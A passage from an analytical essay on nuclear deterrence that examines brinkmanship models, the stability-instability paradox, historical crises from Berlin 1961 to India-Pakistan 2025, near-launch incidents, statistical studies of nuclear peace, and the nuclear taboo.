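where *n* reflects how accident-prone the situation is and *α* how quickly wars end by ordinary means. If *n* is a tenth of *α*, an even fight has about a 2.4 per cent chance of going nuclear, and one in which the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning about 0.9 per cent. Leaders who want to limit the danger may therefore hit harder, to get the war over with. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively.

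The model also shows why nuclear weapons may not save money on armies. Nuclear risk makes war worse for an attacker, which helps deterrence, but it also makes war worse for the defender. A defender that might prefer to give way may therefore need stronger conventional forces to make its promise to fight believable. This is mostly a problem for extended deterrence, where the defender's own survival is not at stake.

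### One small strike

The basic argument against nuclear use is that an attack would not be worth the destruction of the attacker's own society. This argument is much weaker when the attack is a single low-yield weapon fired at a naval task force or an airbase. The victim could respond by destroying the attacker's cities, but its leaders would have to decide whether one airbase was worth losing their own cities in return.

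A leader who is considering such a strike can use the same formula as before, with *r* as the chance that the strike leads to all-out war. If the leader would gain 20 from the strike and lose 1,000 in an all-out war, the strike is worth making only if that chance is below about 2 per cent. If the leader is losing a conventional war and defeat would mean a loss of 500, perhaps because it would end the regime, the limit rises to about 51 per cent. These figures leave out the damage from a limited nuclear reply, which would lower the limit, but a leader facing defeat could still accept a much higher risk of all-out war.

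Limited strikes can also serve as bids. Powell notes that early deterrence theorists had a second answer to the credibility problem, which attracted much less attention than Schelling's. A state would deliberately inflict limited damage on the enemy's society and threaten more. Fearon likewise includes piecemeal nuclear damage among possible bids. In such a contest, states would use nuclear weapons as part of the bargaining, so non-use would end while most cities were still standing.

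The usual reply is that no one could keep a nuclear war limited. According to the Heritage Foundation (2025), despite elaborate plans for limited nuclear wars, many political leaders on both sides of the Cold War concluded that any use of smaller nuclear weapons risked a catastrophic exchange. They reasoned that each side would try to do as much damage as possible, as fast as possible, to limit the damage to itself. That fits the fear of being struck first, which is strongest when one or both arsenals are vulnerable.

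When both arsenals are secure, two countries could still destroy each other after one small strike, and both would still have every reason to avoid that. If mutual vulnerability is enough to deter leaders from starting an all-out war in peacetime, it should also deter them after the first explosion. It is therefore hard to argue both that rational deterrence is highly reliable and that escalation would be automatic. The better argument is that escalation could result from confusion, with communications damaged, commanders acting on old orders, and leaders unable to tell whether the next missile carries one small warhead or several large ones.

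Costlow (2023) objects to treating limited nuclear war as impossible just because it is unpleasant to think about. If governments refuse to plan for keeping such a war limited, they will have to work out how to do so in a crisis, when calm analysis is hardest.

The belief that escalation is inevitable also creates a strategic problem. It restrains a leader who shares it, but if only the victim of a small strike believes it, the victim may see no choice except to surrender or to retaliate and be destroyed. An attacker who guesses this has more reason to strike. The opposite belief is risky too, because a government that is confident it can control escalation will accept nuclear use more readily. Neither view has much evidence behind it, since no two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. I don't expect theory alone to settle the matter, because the answer depends on how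 people and equipment perform under nuclear attack.

### The stability-instability paradox

Safety from all-out nuclear war may also make smaller wars more tempting. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, traces the best-known version of this stability-instability paradox to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. Snyder wrote that if neither side can disarm the other and both know it, they will be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war". In the same sentence, he extended this to the limited use of nuclear weapons, which is easy to forget now that people mostly apply the paradox to conventional fighting.

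Snyder had Europe in mind. Western strategists believed the Soviet side had stronger conventional forces, and feared its army would be free to advance once the threat of massive retaliation was no longer credible.

Kurita thinks the paradox now often favours the weaker army. A state that wants to change the status quo but would lose a full-scale conventional war can provoke its rival, because its nuclear weapons make the rival wary of a full-scale response. The rival then looks for limited ways to retaliate, the first state prepares to counter them, and the danger of nuclear use grows. In Kurita's account, stability between the nuclear arsenals can therefore lead both states to take steps that weaken it.

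In the paradox, a leader is tempted to start a small war because they believe it will probably stay small, whereas in brinkmanship, Schelling's threat deters them because they fear it won't. Both effects can exist, but they cannot both be strong in the same crisis, and which one dominates depends on how likely escalation seems.

Powell's 2015 model combines the two, and its result does not quite match the popular version of the paradox. In the model, the nuclear balance is less stable when each additional unit of military force adds more nuclear risk. A less stable balance makes intense fighting less likely and low-level fighting more likely, so a very stable balance should lead to fewer skirmishes and more large conventional wars. People who cite the paradox to explain border raids and minor provocations are therefore relying on a different mechanism. Schram also offers only qualified support,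 finding that peace is more common when a conventional war could go nuclear, but that the wars that do occur may be more aggressive.

### Restraint without norms, and without guarantees

Like the basic argument, the models do not include the deaths of foreigners in the payoffs. Their players can still go on indefinitely leaving their weapons unused and conceding disputes to whoever cares more, so restraint does not require a moral norm.

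But the same selfish and rational players sometimes stumble into nuclear war. If every crisis carried the 0.6 per cent average risk of the small example, the chance of getting through fifty crises without a disaster would be about 73 per cent. Avey notes that this danger makes competitive risk-taking an awkward part of nuclear revolution theory. If defenders of the status quo reliably have more resolve, they should not need to run risks, and if both sides run them, war becomes more likely. Avey therefore treats risk-taking as one possible consequence of mutual vulnerability, which leaders should come to avoid as they learn how dangerous it is. That may well be right, but the basic game does not guarantee that leaders will learn this.

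Because there are several equilibria, norms could also affect what leaders do. When more than one pattern of behaviour is consistent with self-interest, leaders' expectations of each other help determine which one they follow. Those expectations could come from past crises, from reputation, or from a shared understanding that nuclear weapons are off limits, which even leaders with no moral objection to using them could hold. Restraint can be rational without such a norm, but the norm might be the reason that restraint became the usual practice instead of a contest of limited strikes.

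These models are hard to test against history because nobody can observe resolve directly. Inferring that whichever side didn't back down must have cared more makes the theory true by definition. A fair test needs evidence, from before the outcome was known, of what each side had at stake and how much danger its leaders thought they were in.

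## Crises and wars between nuclear-armed states

If fear of retaliation stops states from using nuclear weapons, its effect should be clearest when two nuclear-armed states come close to war, because their leaders then have a reason to consider using them. In a few cases, tapes, minutes and letters record what leaders said before anyone knew how the crisis would end. These records are good for the United States in the early 1960s, patchy for the Soviet Union, and poor for China, India and Pakistan.

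### Berlin, 1961

West Berlin lay about 100 miles inside communist territory, and Western troops could not have held it by conventional means. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, renewed his demand that they leave. Gavin thinks there would probably have been no crisis without nuclear weapons, because the United States would not have promised to defend such an exposed city if it could not threaten nuclear war.

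In September 1961, the United States had thousands of weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach America, plus a force of long-range bombers. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked out a surprise attack on Soviet bases by a small number of bombers, and thought it had a fair chance of success. President Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to question his generals about it. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already told him that some Soviet weapons would probably hit the United States even if the Americans struck first. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, argued that if a general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should start it.

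Some of Kennedy's advisers objected to Kaysen's plan because they feared the Soviet weapons that would survive it, and others because it disgusted them. In Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, the presidential adviser Theodore Sorensen tells Kaysen he is crazy. Both reactions came from the same small group in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from this episode which of them would have been enough to stop the plan.

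Kennedy also read a memo in which Schelling recommended that any nuclear strike over Berlin aim to frighten Soviet leaders rather than win the battle. Bundy noted that the memo had made a deep impression on the president. But Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might mistake a warning shot for the start of an all-out attack and fire everything they had. A president who foresaw this would have reason either to strike massively at the outset or not to strike at all.

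In May 1961 Khrushchev told other Soviet leaders that the chance of avoiding war over Berlin was better than 95 per cent. By the brinkmanship formula, a leader who accepts a 5 per cent risk of disaster must value the stake at about a nineteenth of the harm the disaster would do. Khrushchev was guessing at the odds of war, not of nuclear war, and he surely did not make this calculation. Even so, he was accepting more danger than nuclear revolution theory would predict.

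Nuclear weapons had little to do with how the crisis ended. East Germany began walling off West Berlin on 13 August, which stopped its citizens from fleeing. Both sides could accept the wall, and Khrushchev let his deadline lapse in October.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. In return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

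*The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) reconstructs what each side could have fired. A full American attack would have used more than 3,500 weapons, with the combined force of about 6.3 billion tons of TNT. The Soviet Union had about 42 missiles on its own soil that could reach the United States, no long-range missiles on submarines, and 160 long-range bombers that would have had to get through strong air defences. A Soviet general later said that his leaders knew American strategic forces outnumbered theirs by about 17 to 1.

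The missiles in Cuba improved the Soviet position somewhat. Six to eight were operational by 28 October and could reach Washington, New Orleans or Dallas. A single one-megaton warhead on such a city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

An American first strike might have prevented Soviet retaliation against American cities, but nobody could have guaranteed Kennedy that it would. If each of the 42 missiles had a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, about two would have survived on average, and the chance of at least one surviving would have been 88 per cent. The missiles were in fact at a handful of sites and took a long time to prepare for launch, so a well-informed attacker might have done better.

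In a meeting he secretly recorded on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy sounded as if the number of weapons hardly mattered. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he said of the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, reported that the Joint Chiefs thought the missiles in Cuba would change the strategic balance substantially, but he thought they would not change it at all. Three days later Kennedy told the Chiefs that if he attacked Cuba and the Soviet Union took Berlin in reply, his only option would be to fire nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative". In a budget meeting that December, he said that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him.

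Bundy later stated this attitude as a general rule. In 1969 he wrote that any real political leader would recognize in advance that a decision leading to one hydrogen bomb falling on one of his own cities would be a catastrophic blunder.

Maxwell Taylor, who had succeeded Lemnitzer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed. He wrote during the crisis that the United States had the strategic advantage and that this was no time to run scared. In the 1980s, the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied the American records and found no sign that Kennedy and his advisers had counted warheads and decided on that basis to be tough. He thought Soviet leaders had probably worried about their inferiority more than the Americans had relied on their lead.

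Khrushchev expected a nuclear war to be ruinous. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that once war began, neither of them would be able to stop it. Fidel Castro then urged him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev refused, replying that the United States would suffer huge losses, but so would the Soviet Union and its allies, and that Cuba would burn first. His reply is an unusually clear statement of the deterrence argument by a leader who controlled nuclear weapons. The argument assumes that leaders put their country's survival first, but Castro, who didn't control the weapons, was ready to see Cuba destroyed.

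Other things also restrained the Americans during the Cuban missile crisis. Most of their military leaders thought conventional forces could take Cuba, so they had little need for nuclear weapons there. President Kennedy feared a Soviet move against Berlin. His brother Robert compared a surprise air strike on the missile sites to Pearl Harbor, a moral objection that applied even to conventional bombs. Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted a bargain, and the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, stresses how committed both were to creative diplomacy once they had blundered into the confrontation.

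### How much retaliation was enough

Waltz and Bundy can cite the Cuban missile crisis as strong support. The United States had a 17-to-1 nuclear lead but never came close to choosing an all-out first strike, and Kennedy talked as if even a few surviving Soviet warheads would be too many. The crisis fits Jervis's stricter version of the argument less well, because if restraint required assured retaliation, Kennedy should have shown more interest in exploiting his advantage while it lasted.

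Norris counts more than 550 Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles in 1962, many probably aimed at European targets. If the United States had attacked, most American cities might have survived Soviet retaliation, but London, Paris and Bonn probably would not have. A president who valued his allies therefore already faced something close to assured retaliation. This slightly supports Jervis's argument, but only if leaders care about foreign cities, which the basic argument was not supposed to require.

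A second difficulty is that Kennedy accepted a good deal of danger even though he thought one warhead was too many. He put American bombers on their highest alert short of war and let the military prepare an invasion. Sorensen recalled him putting the odds of war at between one in three and even. Fear of retaliation can explain why Kennedy did not order a nuclear strike, and brinkmanship can explain why he took other steps that might have led to one, but neither explanation implies that the crisis was safe.

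The invasion would have been far more dangerous than its planners knew. The CIA never detected the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had brought to Cuba for use against a landing. McNamara did not believe that the warheads for the larger missiles had arrived, although most of the nuclear warheads were already on the island when the blockade began. Norris reports that Moscow had authorised its commander in Cuba to use the short-range weapons if the Americans landed and he lost contact with home, and that Khrushchev withdrew this permission after Kennedy's speech on 22 October. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev ever gave that permission. Either way, the short-range weapons could not deter an invasion, because its planners did not know about them.

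Norris also questions the idea that secure arsenals make crises safer. In 1962 American and Soviet forces were relatively immature, and an alert on one side did not automatically trigger an alert on the other. Later, when the arsenals were closer to equal and better connected to warning systems, a similar sequence of precautions might have run out of control. A defender of assured retaliation would answer that later leaders could afford to wait, since no first strike would have disarmed them. Both points seem right, because secure weapons remove a reason to strike first, but the alert and warning systems that keep them ready add ways for a crisis to get out of control.

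### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty men. More fighting followed there and, in August, on the Xinjiang border in China's far west. The Soviet Union had around a thousand intercontinental missiles. China had first tested a bomb in 1964 and probably had a few dozen weapons at most, carried by bombers and missiles that could reach cities in the Soviet Far East but not Moscow.

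That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. According to the analyst Michael Gerson's history of the conflict, Chinese leaders took little notice of Soviet nuclear threats until late August, but took them very seriously after the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out its allies about a strike. Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport in September. The two governments opened talks in October, and China's leaders left the capital in case the talks were cover for an attack.

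What Soviet leaders said to each other is much less certain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. According to Shevchenko, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, answered that a massive attack would mean world war, while one or two bombs would leave Moscow fighting an endless guerrilla war against hundreds of millions of people. If this second-hand account is accurate, the main worries were a wider war and an unwinnable occupation, and Chinese nuclear retaliation was a much smaller concern. Washington's attitude also mattered, because the Nixon administration had signalled that it did not want China crushed.

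The episode is hard to explain under almost any version of the theory. China, with a tiny arsenal, attacked Soviet troops, which Soviet nuclear weapons should have prevented. The Soviet Union then held back, though China had nothing like an assured second strike. Perhaps the threat of a few Chinese bombs on Vladivostok was enough to deter it, as Waltz would expect, but that reason does not appear in the surviving evidence.

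### India and Pakistan, 1999 to 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. The fighting lasted until late July 1999 and, by most counts, killed around a thousand soldiers. Neither government has published the size of its arsenal. Each probably had no more than a few dozen weapons in 1999, enough to devastate several of the other's cities, although Pakistan probably could not have destroyed a country as large as India.

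India counter-attacked uphill with heavy losses and ordered its air force not to cross the Line of Control. Gerchicoff (2013) argues in *Restraining Kargil* that nuclear deterrence is the most compelling explanation for why the fighting did not grow into full-scale war. India's decision fits that explanation, but India also had other reasons for restraint. It was slowly winning without crossing the line, and its restraint brought it diplomatic support. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that nuclear weapons probably both prevented a big war at Kargil and encouraged a small one, because Pakistan's generals expected their arsenal to protect them from a full Indian response.

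The nuclear signals at Kargil were vague. On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", but a spokesman soon said he had not meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, who worked for President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations, and that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif seemed surprised when Clinton raised them. Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied that anything had moved. Sharif later said the army had also hidden the details of the Kargil operation from him. Pakistan may therefore have had two decision-makers in 1999, although deterrence theory usually assumes that a state has only one.

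The most useful Indian testimony concerns the next crisis, which began when gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001. India kept its army mobilised for months but did not invade. Brajesh Mishra, the prime minister's national security adviser, later said that the government had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian forces crossed the border. He thought their use was "uncertain, perhaps doubtful", but he expected an all-out war. Delay also mattered, because by the time the Indian army was ready, Pakistan's was too. India's defence minister took a harder line in public, saying that India could survive a strike and hit back, and that Pakistan would then be finished. He was claiming that India could deter Pakistan without being fully vulnerable in return.

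By May 2025 India and Pakistan each had roughly 160 to 180 warheads, according to figures Sood cites. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck nine sites, some in Pakistan's heartland of Punjab, that it linked to terrorist groups. Over the next three days both sides attacked with drones and missiles, and on 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) says that the fighting crossed earlier thresholds in geographic reach and weapons used, and warns that false information from both sides still obscures what happened.

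One of the bases was Nur Khan, which is just over a mile from the military body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The political scientist Christopher Clary told Reuters that the strike may have looked more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended. The conventional attack came close to the kind of target that, if hit, might make a government fear for its ability to retaliate.

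No minutes of either government's discussions are public. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) reports that Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear weapons, then cancelled it as American pressure for a ceasefire peaked. Although Yusuf is a former national security adviser of Pakistan, this account and Sood's agree that nuclear threats were almost absent in 2025 and that Washington played a large part in ending the fighting, which India denies. Yusuf and Zeb add that the two countries do not normally keep their weapons ready to fire. Pakistan would have had to take several preparatory steps before it could credibly threaten nuclear use, and they see no public evidence that it began them in any of the crises they studied.

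Fear of nuclear war probably limited the fighting. Neither army tried to seize territory, and after the first night both sides kept their aircraft in their own airspace. But Sood points out that neither army has the forces to change the border in Kashmir, and India had declared limited aims from the start. The threat of retaliation did not prevent air and missile strikes deep inside a nuclear-armed country.

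### Near-launches and the case for luck

All these crises ended without nuclear use, but that does not prove that the people in charge had the danger under control. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of organisations by searching, mainly in military archives, for safety problems in the American nuclear forces. According to one theory, well-run organisations can make hazardous technology very safe through training and backup systems. According to the other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct a mistake.

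Sagan expected the nuclear forces to support the optimists and came away closer to Perrow. During the Cuban crisis he found:

- a guard in Duluth who shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and set off alarms at other bases; at one of them a wiring fault sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off;
- a test missile that the Air Force launched on schedule from Vandenberg in California, while other missiles at the same base stood ready for war;
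- a radar station that reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone was running a training tape when a satellite came over the horizon.

Some of these incidents came from the safety measures themselves. Alarms, extra radars and dispersed aircraft all added new ways to fail.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain believed that war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing. The story became widely known forty years later at a conference of former American, Soviet and Cuban officials in Havana, which *Arms Control Today*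 covered in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

Deterrence theorists reply that it was no coincidence that the false alarms ended well. The people who received the warnings mostly disbelieved them, partly because a real attack made no sense. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he reasoned from mutual vulnerability that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. In November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on American warning screens as a mass Soviet attack, officers checked their radars and satellites before recommending anything drastic. Leaders with secure forces can wait for such checks.

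The reply applies best to leaders and officers who have time, information and working communications. It applies much less to a submarine captain out of contact with Moscow, and not at all to a badly wired alarm. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed if the faulty satellites had shown five hundred missiles.

Stories of near-launches, on the other hand, can make the risk seem higher than it was. Researchers collect the frightening ones, and even many of these incidents would have needed several more failures to cause an explosion. Estimating the risk from them would require knowing how often the remaining safeguards would have worked, which nobody has observed.

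### Counting wars and crises

Statistical studies draw on many cases rather than a few famous ones. Most treat each pair of states in each year as one observation and estimate how the chance of conflict varies with the pair's nuclear status, allowing for other influences such as distance and alliances. Because no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, these studies test whether nuclear weapons prevent *conventional* war.

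In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) analyzed hundreds of thousands of observations of pairs of states. War was more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped sharply, but smaller clashes remained possible. Rauchhaus took this combination as support for the stability-instability paradox.

Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined the data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. Taken literally, the earlier estimate meant that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without the weapons. Bell and Miller (2013) traced this implausible figure to a computational error. Models of this kind easily produce absurd numbers when one group contains no wars. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly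 less likely to fight wars or significantly more prone to small clashes. They point to other reasons for peace between nuclear states, including that most are far apart and that a conventional war between great powers would be terrible anyway.

"Not significantly less likely" does not mean "equally likely", and some rough arithmetic shows why. Pairs of nuclear states have built up about 1,500 years of joint history since 1949. Suppose that similar pairs without nuclear weapons would start a war once every 1,000 years, which is an invented but not outlandish figure. Compare a world where nuclear weapons make no difference with one where they prevent nine wars in ten:

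| Wars between nuclear states in 1,500 pair-years | Chance if the weapons make no difference | Chance if they prevent 90% of wars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Exactly one | 33% | 13% |

Whether the statistical record supports deterrence depends on whether Kargil, which is near the usual threshold of a thousand battle deaths, counts as a war. If it doesn't, the record contains no wars and favours deterrence by about four to one, but if it does, the record contains one war and favours the opposite conclusion by between two and three to one. No statistical method can draw a firm conclusion from data this sensitive to how a single conflict is classified.

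The results also depend on which pairs of states are compared. Bell and Miller pooled all pairs, so India and Pakistan went into the same model as countries that have never had a quarrel. Bailo and Goldsmith, in *No paradox here?*, criticise this practice in earlier research. They instead compare each nuclear pair with a synthetic counterfactual, an artificial pair built from similar non-nuclear pairs. Studies that allow for such differences in other ways have again found a deterrent effect. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) still describes the results of this research as mixed, and attributes this to the neglect of indirect conflicts.

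Another weakness is that these studies mostly record whether a state has nuclear weapons, while the theory is about whether those weapons would survive an attack. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) addresses this with a new dataset on how stable each nuclear relationship was. In its formal model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Vulnerable arsenals would then help prevent conventional war by making any war terrifying, while secure arsenals would make it safer to fight.

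Other researchers have studied whether having more nuclear weapons than an opponent helps in a dispute. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change course. Nuclear-armed states got their way about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. In Avey's summary, their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) concludes that nuclear weapons and nuclear superiority help states to deter but not to compel, largely because the side defending what it has cares more. The main weakness of this evidence is that governments choose when to make threats. A powerful state may get most of what it wants without an open threat, and make one only in the hard cases that remain.

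Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion about superiority. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, counting each confrontation once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal achieved their main goals a little over half the time, and states with the smaller one about one time in seven. A larger arsenal could have this effect by limiting the damage its owner would suffer in a war, as missile defence does in Powell's model.

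Kroenig's 52 observations from 20 crises are not independent, since one side's success is usually the other's failure. The state with more warheads, often the United States, also tended to have stronger conventional forces. A few judgements about who won can also change the result. Kroenig reasonably counts Cuba as an American victory, but Kennedy agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey to get it, and on the White House tapes he does not sound as if the 17-to-1 American lead in warheads gave him confidence.

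### What a run of zeros can prove

If the yearly risk of nuclear use were constant, the highest value compatible with 81 years of non-use at 95 per cent confidence would be the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05,

which is about 3.6 per cent. With any higher risk, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The lowest compatible risk is zero.

A risk of 3.6 per cent a year implies a 31 per cent chance of nuclear use in the next decade. Most people who study the question would probably guess that the risk is lower. The record does not show that it is that high, but can't rule it out. The limit is weaker still for the period of mutual vulnerability, which Lieber and Press date to the mid-1960s, because 61 years without use are consistent with a yearly risk of up to 4.8 per cent.

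The yearly risk has surely not been constant, since most of the danger must have come in a few weeks of crisis. It may therefore make more sense to count crises. The five dangerous periods of 1961, 1962, 1969, 1999 and 2025 all passed without nuclear use. By the same calculation, that is compatible with a chance of nuclear use of up to 45 per cent in each. One list has thirteen incidents in which a weapon nearly went off. The fact that none did is compatible with a chance of an explosion of up to 21 per cent each time.

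The count also doesn't show why nuclear weapons were not used. In the Berlin and Cuba crises, fear of retaliation, conscience and the hope of settling matters by other means all favored restraint. These motives are easier to separate when a nuclear-armed state fights an opponent that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

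## Restraint against opponents that could not retaliate

The United States has fought several large wars since 1945 against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. It settled for a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, where it accepted defeat, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands War. Fear of nuclear retaliation by these opponents cannot explain the restraint, because none of them could retaliate that way.

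### Tannenwald's test

Tannenwald used such wars to make the best-known case for a nuclear taboo. A taboo is a belief, so non-use alone cannot prove that one exists. In her 1999 article, she therefore sets out what officials would have said in private under each explanation. If only material interests mattered, they would have discussed the risk of a wider war, the supply of bombs and the military value of using them. If a taboo mattered, the records should also contain what she calls "taboo talk". An official with no moral qualms might count other people's outrage as a drawback, while one who shared the taboo would say that nuclear use was simply wrong. Tannenwald also asks whether supporters or opponents of nuclear use had to justify themselves.

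Her comparison starts with Japan in 1945. American officials assumed that they would use the bomb once it was ready, the few doubters had to make the case against it, and at least 80 per cent of Americans polled afterwards approved. Neither Japan in 1945 nor Iraq in 1991 could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so something else must explain why the United States used them only against Japan. The explanation need not be moral opinion, because the stakes and the conventional alternatives had also changed.

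### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States fought no major war during the four years when it alone had the bomb. It could have used its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union before Moscow built its own, but President Truman showed no interest.

Truman's attitude changed within days of Hiroshima. On 10 August 1945 he stopped further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes how he then set the bomb apart from other weapons by giving custody of it to a civilian agency and reserving for himself the decision to use it. When the military asked for custody in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he refused. He said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people.

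But Truman did not rule out using the bomb. The air force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities, as it had in Japan, and in September 1948 the government told the military to be ready to use them if the president decided to.

The United States also had practical reasons for restraint. It had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and roughly fifty in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have retaliated without nuclear weapons by overrunning much of Western Europe. The monopoly years are therefore weaker evidence for a taboo than they first appear, and by Tannenwald's account the taboo hardly existed yet.

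### Korea, 1950–53

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force in November 1950 and threatened the American-led armies with defeat. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb the year before but had little ability to attack the United States.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons for not using atomic bombs in Korea. The stockpile was small and might be needed in Europe, there were few good targets, and a bomb that failed to decide the battle would lose its power to deter. Diplomats worried about world opinion, especially in Asia. One State Department official warned that people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington.

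Some officials also objected on moral grounds. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, said that after destroying Chinese cities Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain". Both men were speaking in retrospect, and citing a moral objection makes a speaker look better than admitting to a shortage of bombs. General Matthew Ridgway later called nuclear use in anything short of retaliation or national survival "the ultimate in immorality". Yet in April 1951 Washington gave him authority to order an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

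People also disagreed about whether there were good targets. In March 1951 researchers from Johns Hopkins University told General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces in Korea and favoured using the bomb, that there were many large targets but that his forces were poorly prepared to hit them. Tannenwald notes that supporters of nuclear use were more likely than opponents to see good targets. She suspects that distaste for the weapons had also slowed preparations for using them on the battlefield. That is plausible, but generals who saw little military value in the weapons would also have had little reason to prepare.

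President Eisenhower provides better evidence, because he was willing to use nuclear weapons. The shortage was over when he took office in 1953, and the stockpile reached 1,187 bombs that year. The National Security Council discussed their use seven times that spring. Eisenhower argued that they would be cheaper than conventional ammunition and suggested the Kaesong area as a target. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", and wanted to change that opinion because the government was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use. Both men were speaking privately and had no reason to invent an obstacle they wanted to remove.

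Their remarks show that they believed a taboo existed, but don't show that it would have stopped them. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and gained time, but she grants that the bomb went unused partly because China chose to settle. If the talks had collapsed, the United States might have carried out the plan and ended the record of non-use.

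### Vietnam

The practical explanations account less well for Vietnam, where the United States lost despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed North Vietnam's ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered "very little, if at all".

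Neither president seriously considered using nuclear weapons. McNamara said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case for it, and at a conference in 1997 he insisted that nuclear use had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued to Johnson in 1965 that nuclear attacks on the Chinese would also put great pressure on Moscow to intervene and suggest that Americans used such weapons only on non-white people. The Joint Chiefs were less worried about a wider war, and in 1964 they told McNamara that nuclear weapons would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese attack.

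Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, discovered by accident how strong the official opposition was. In 1965 he described some imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would have had only conventional effects on the target. In another, the explosion would have occurred in the United States. The planners rejected all of them. Concern about civilian deaths cannot explain that reaction, although a practical wish to keep a clear line between nuclear and conventional war might.

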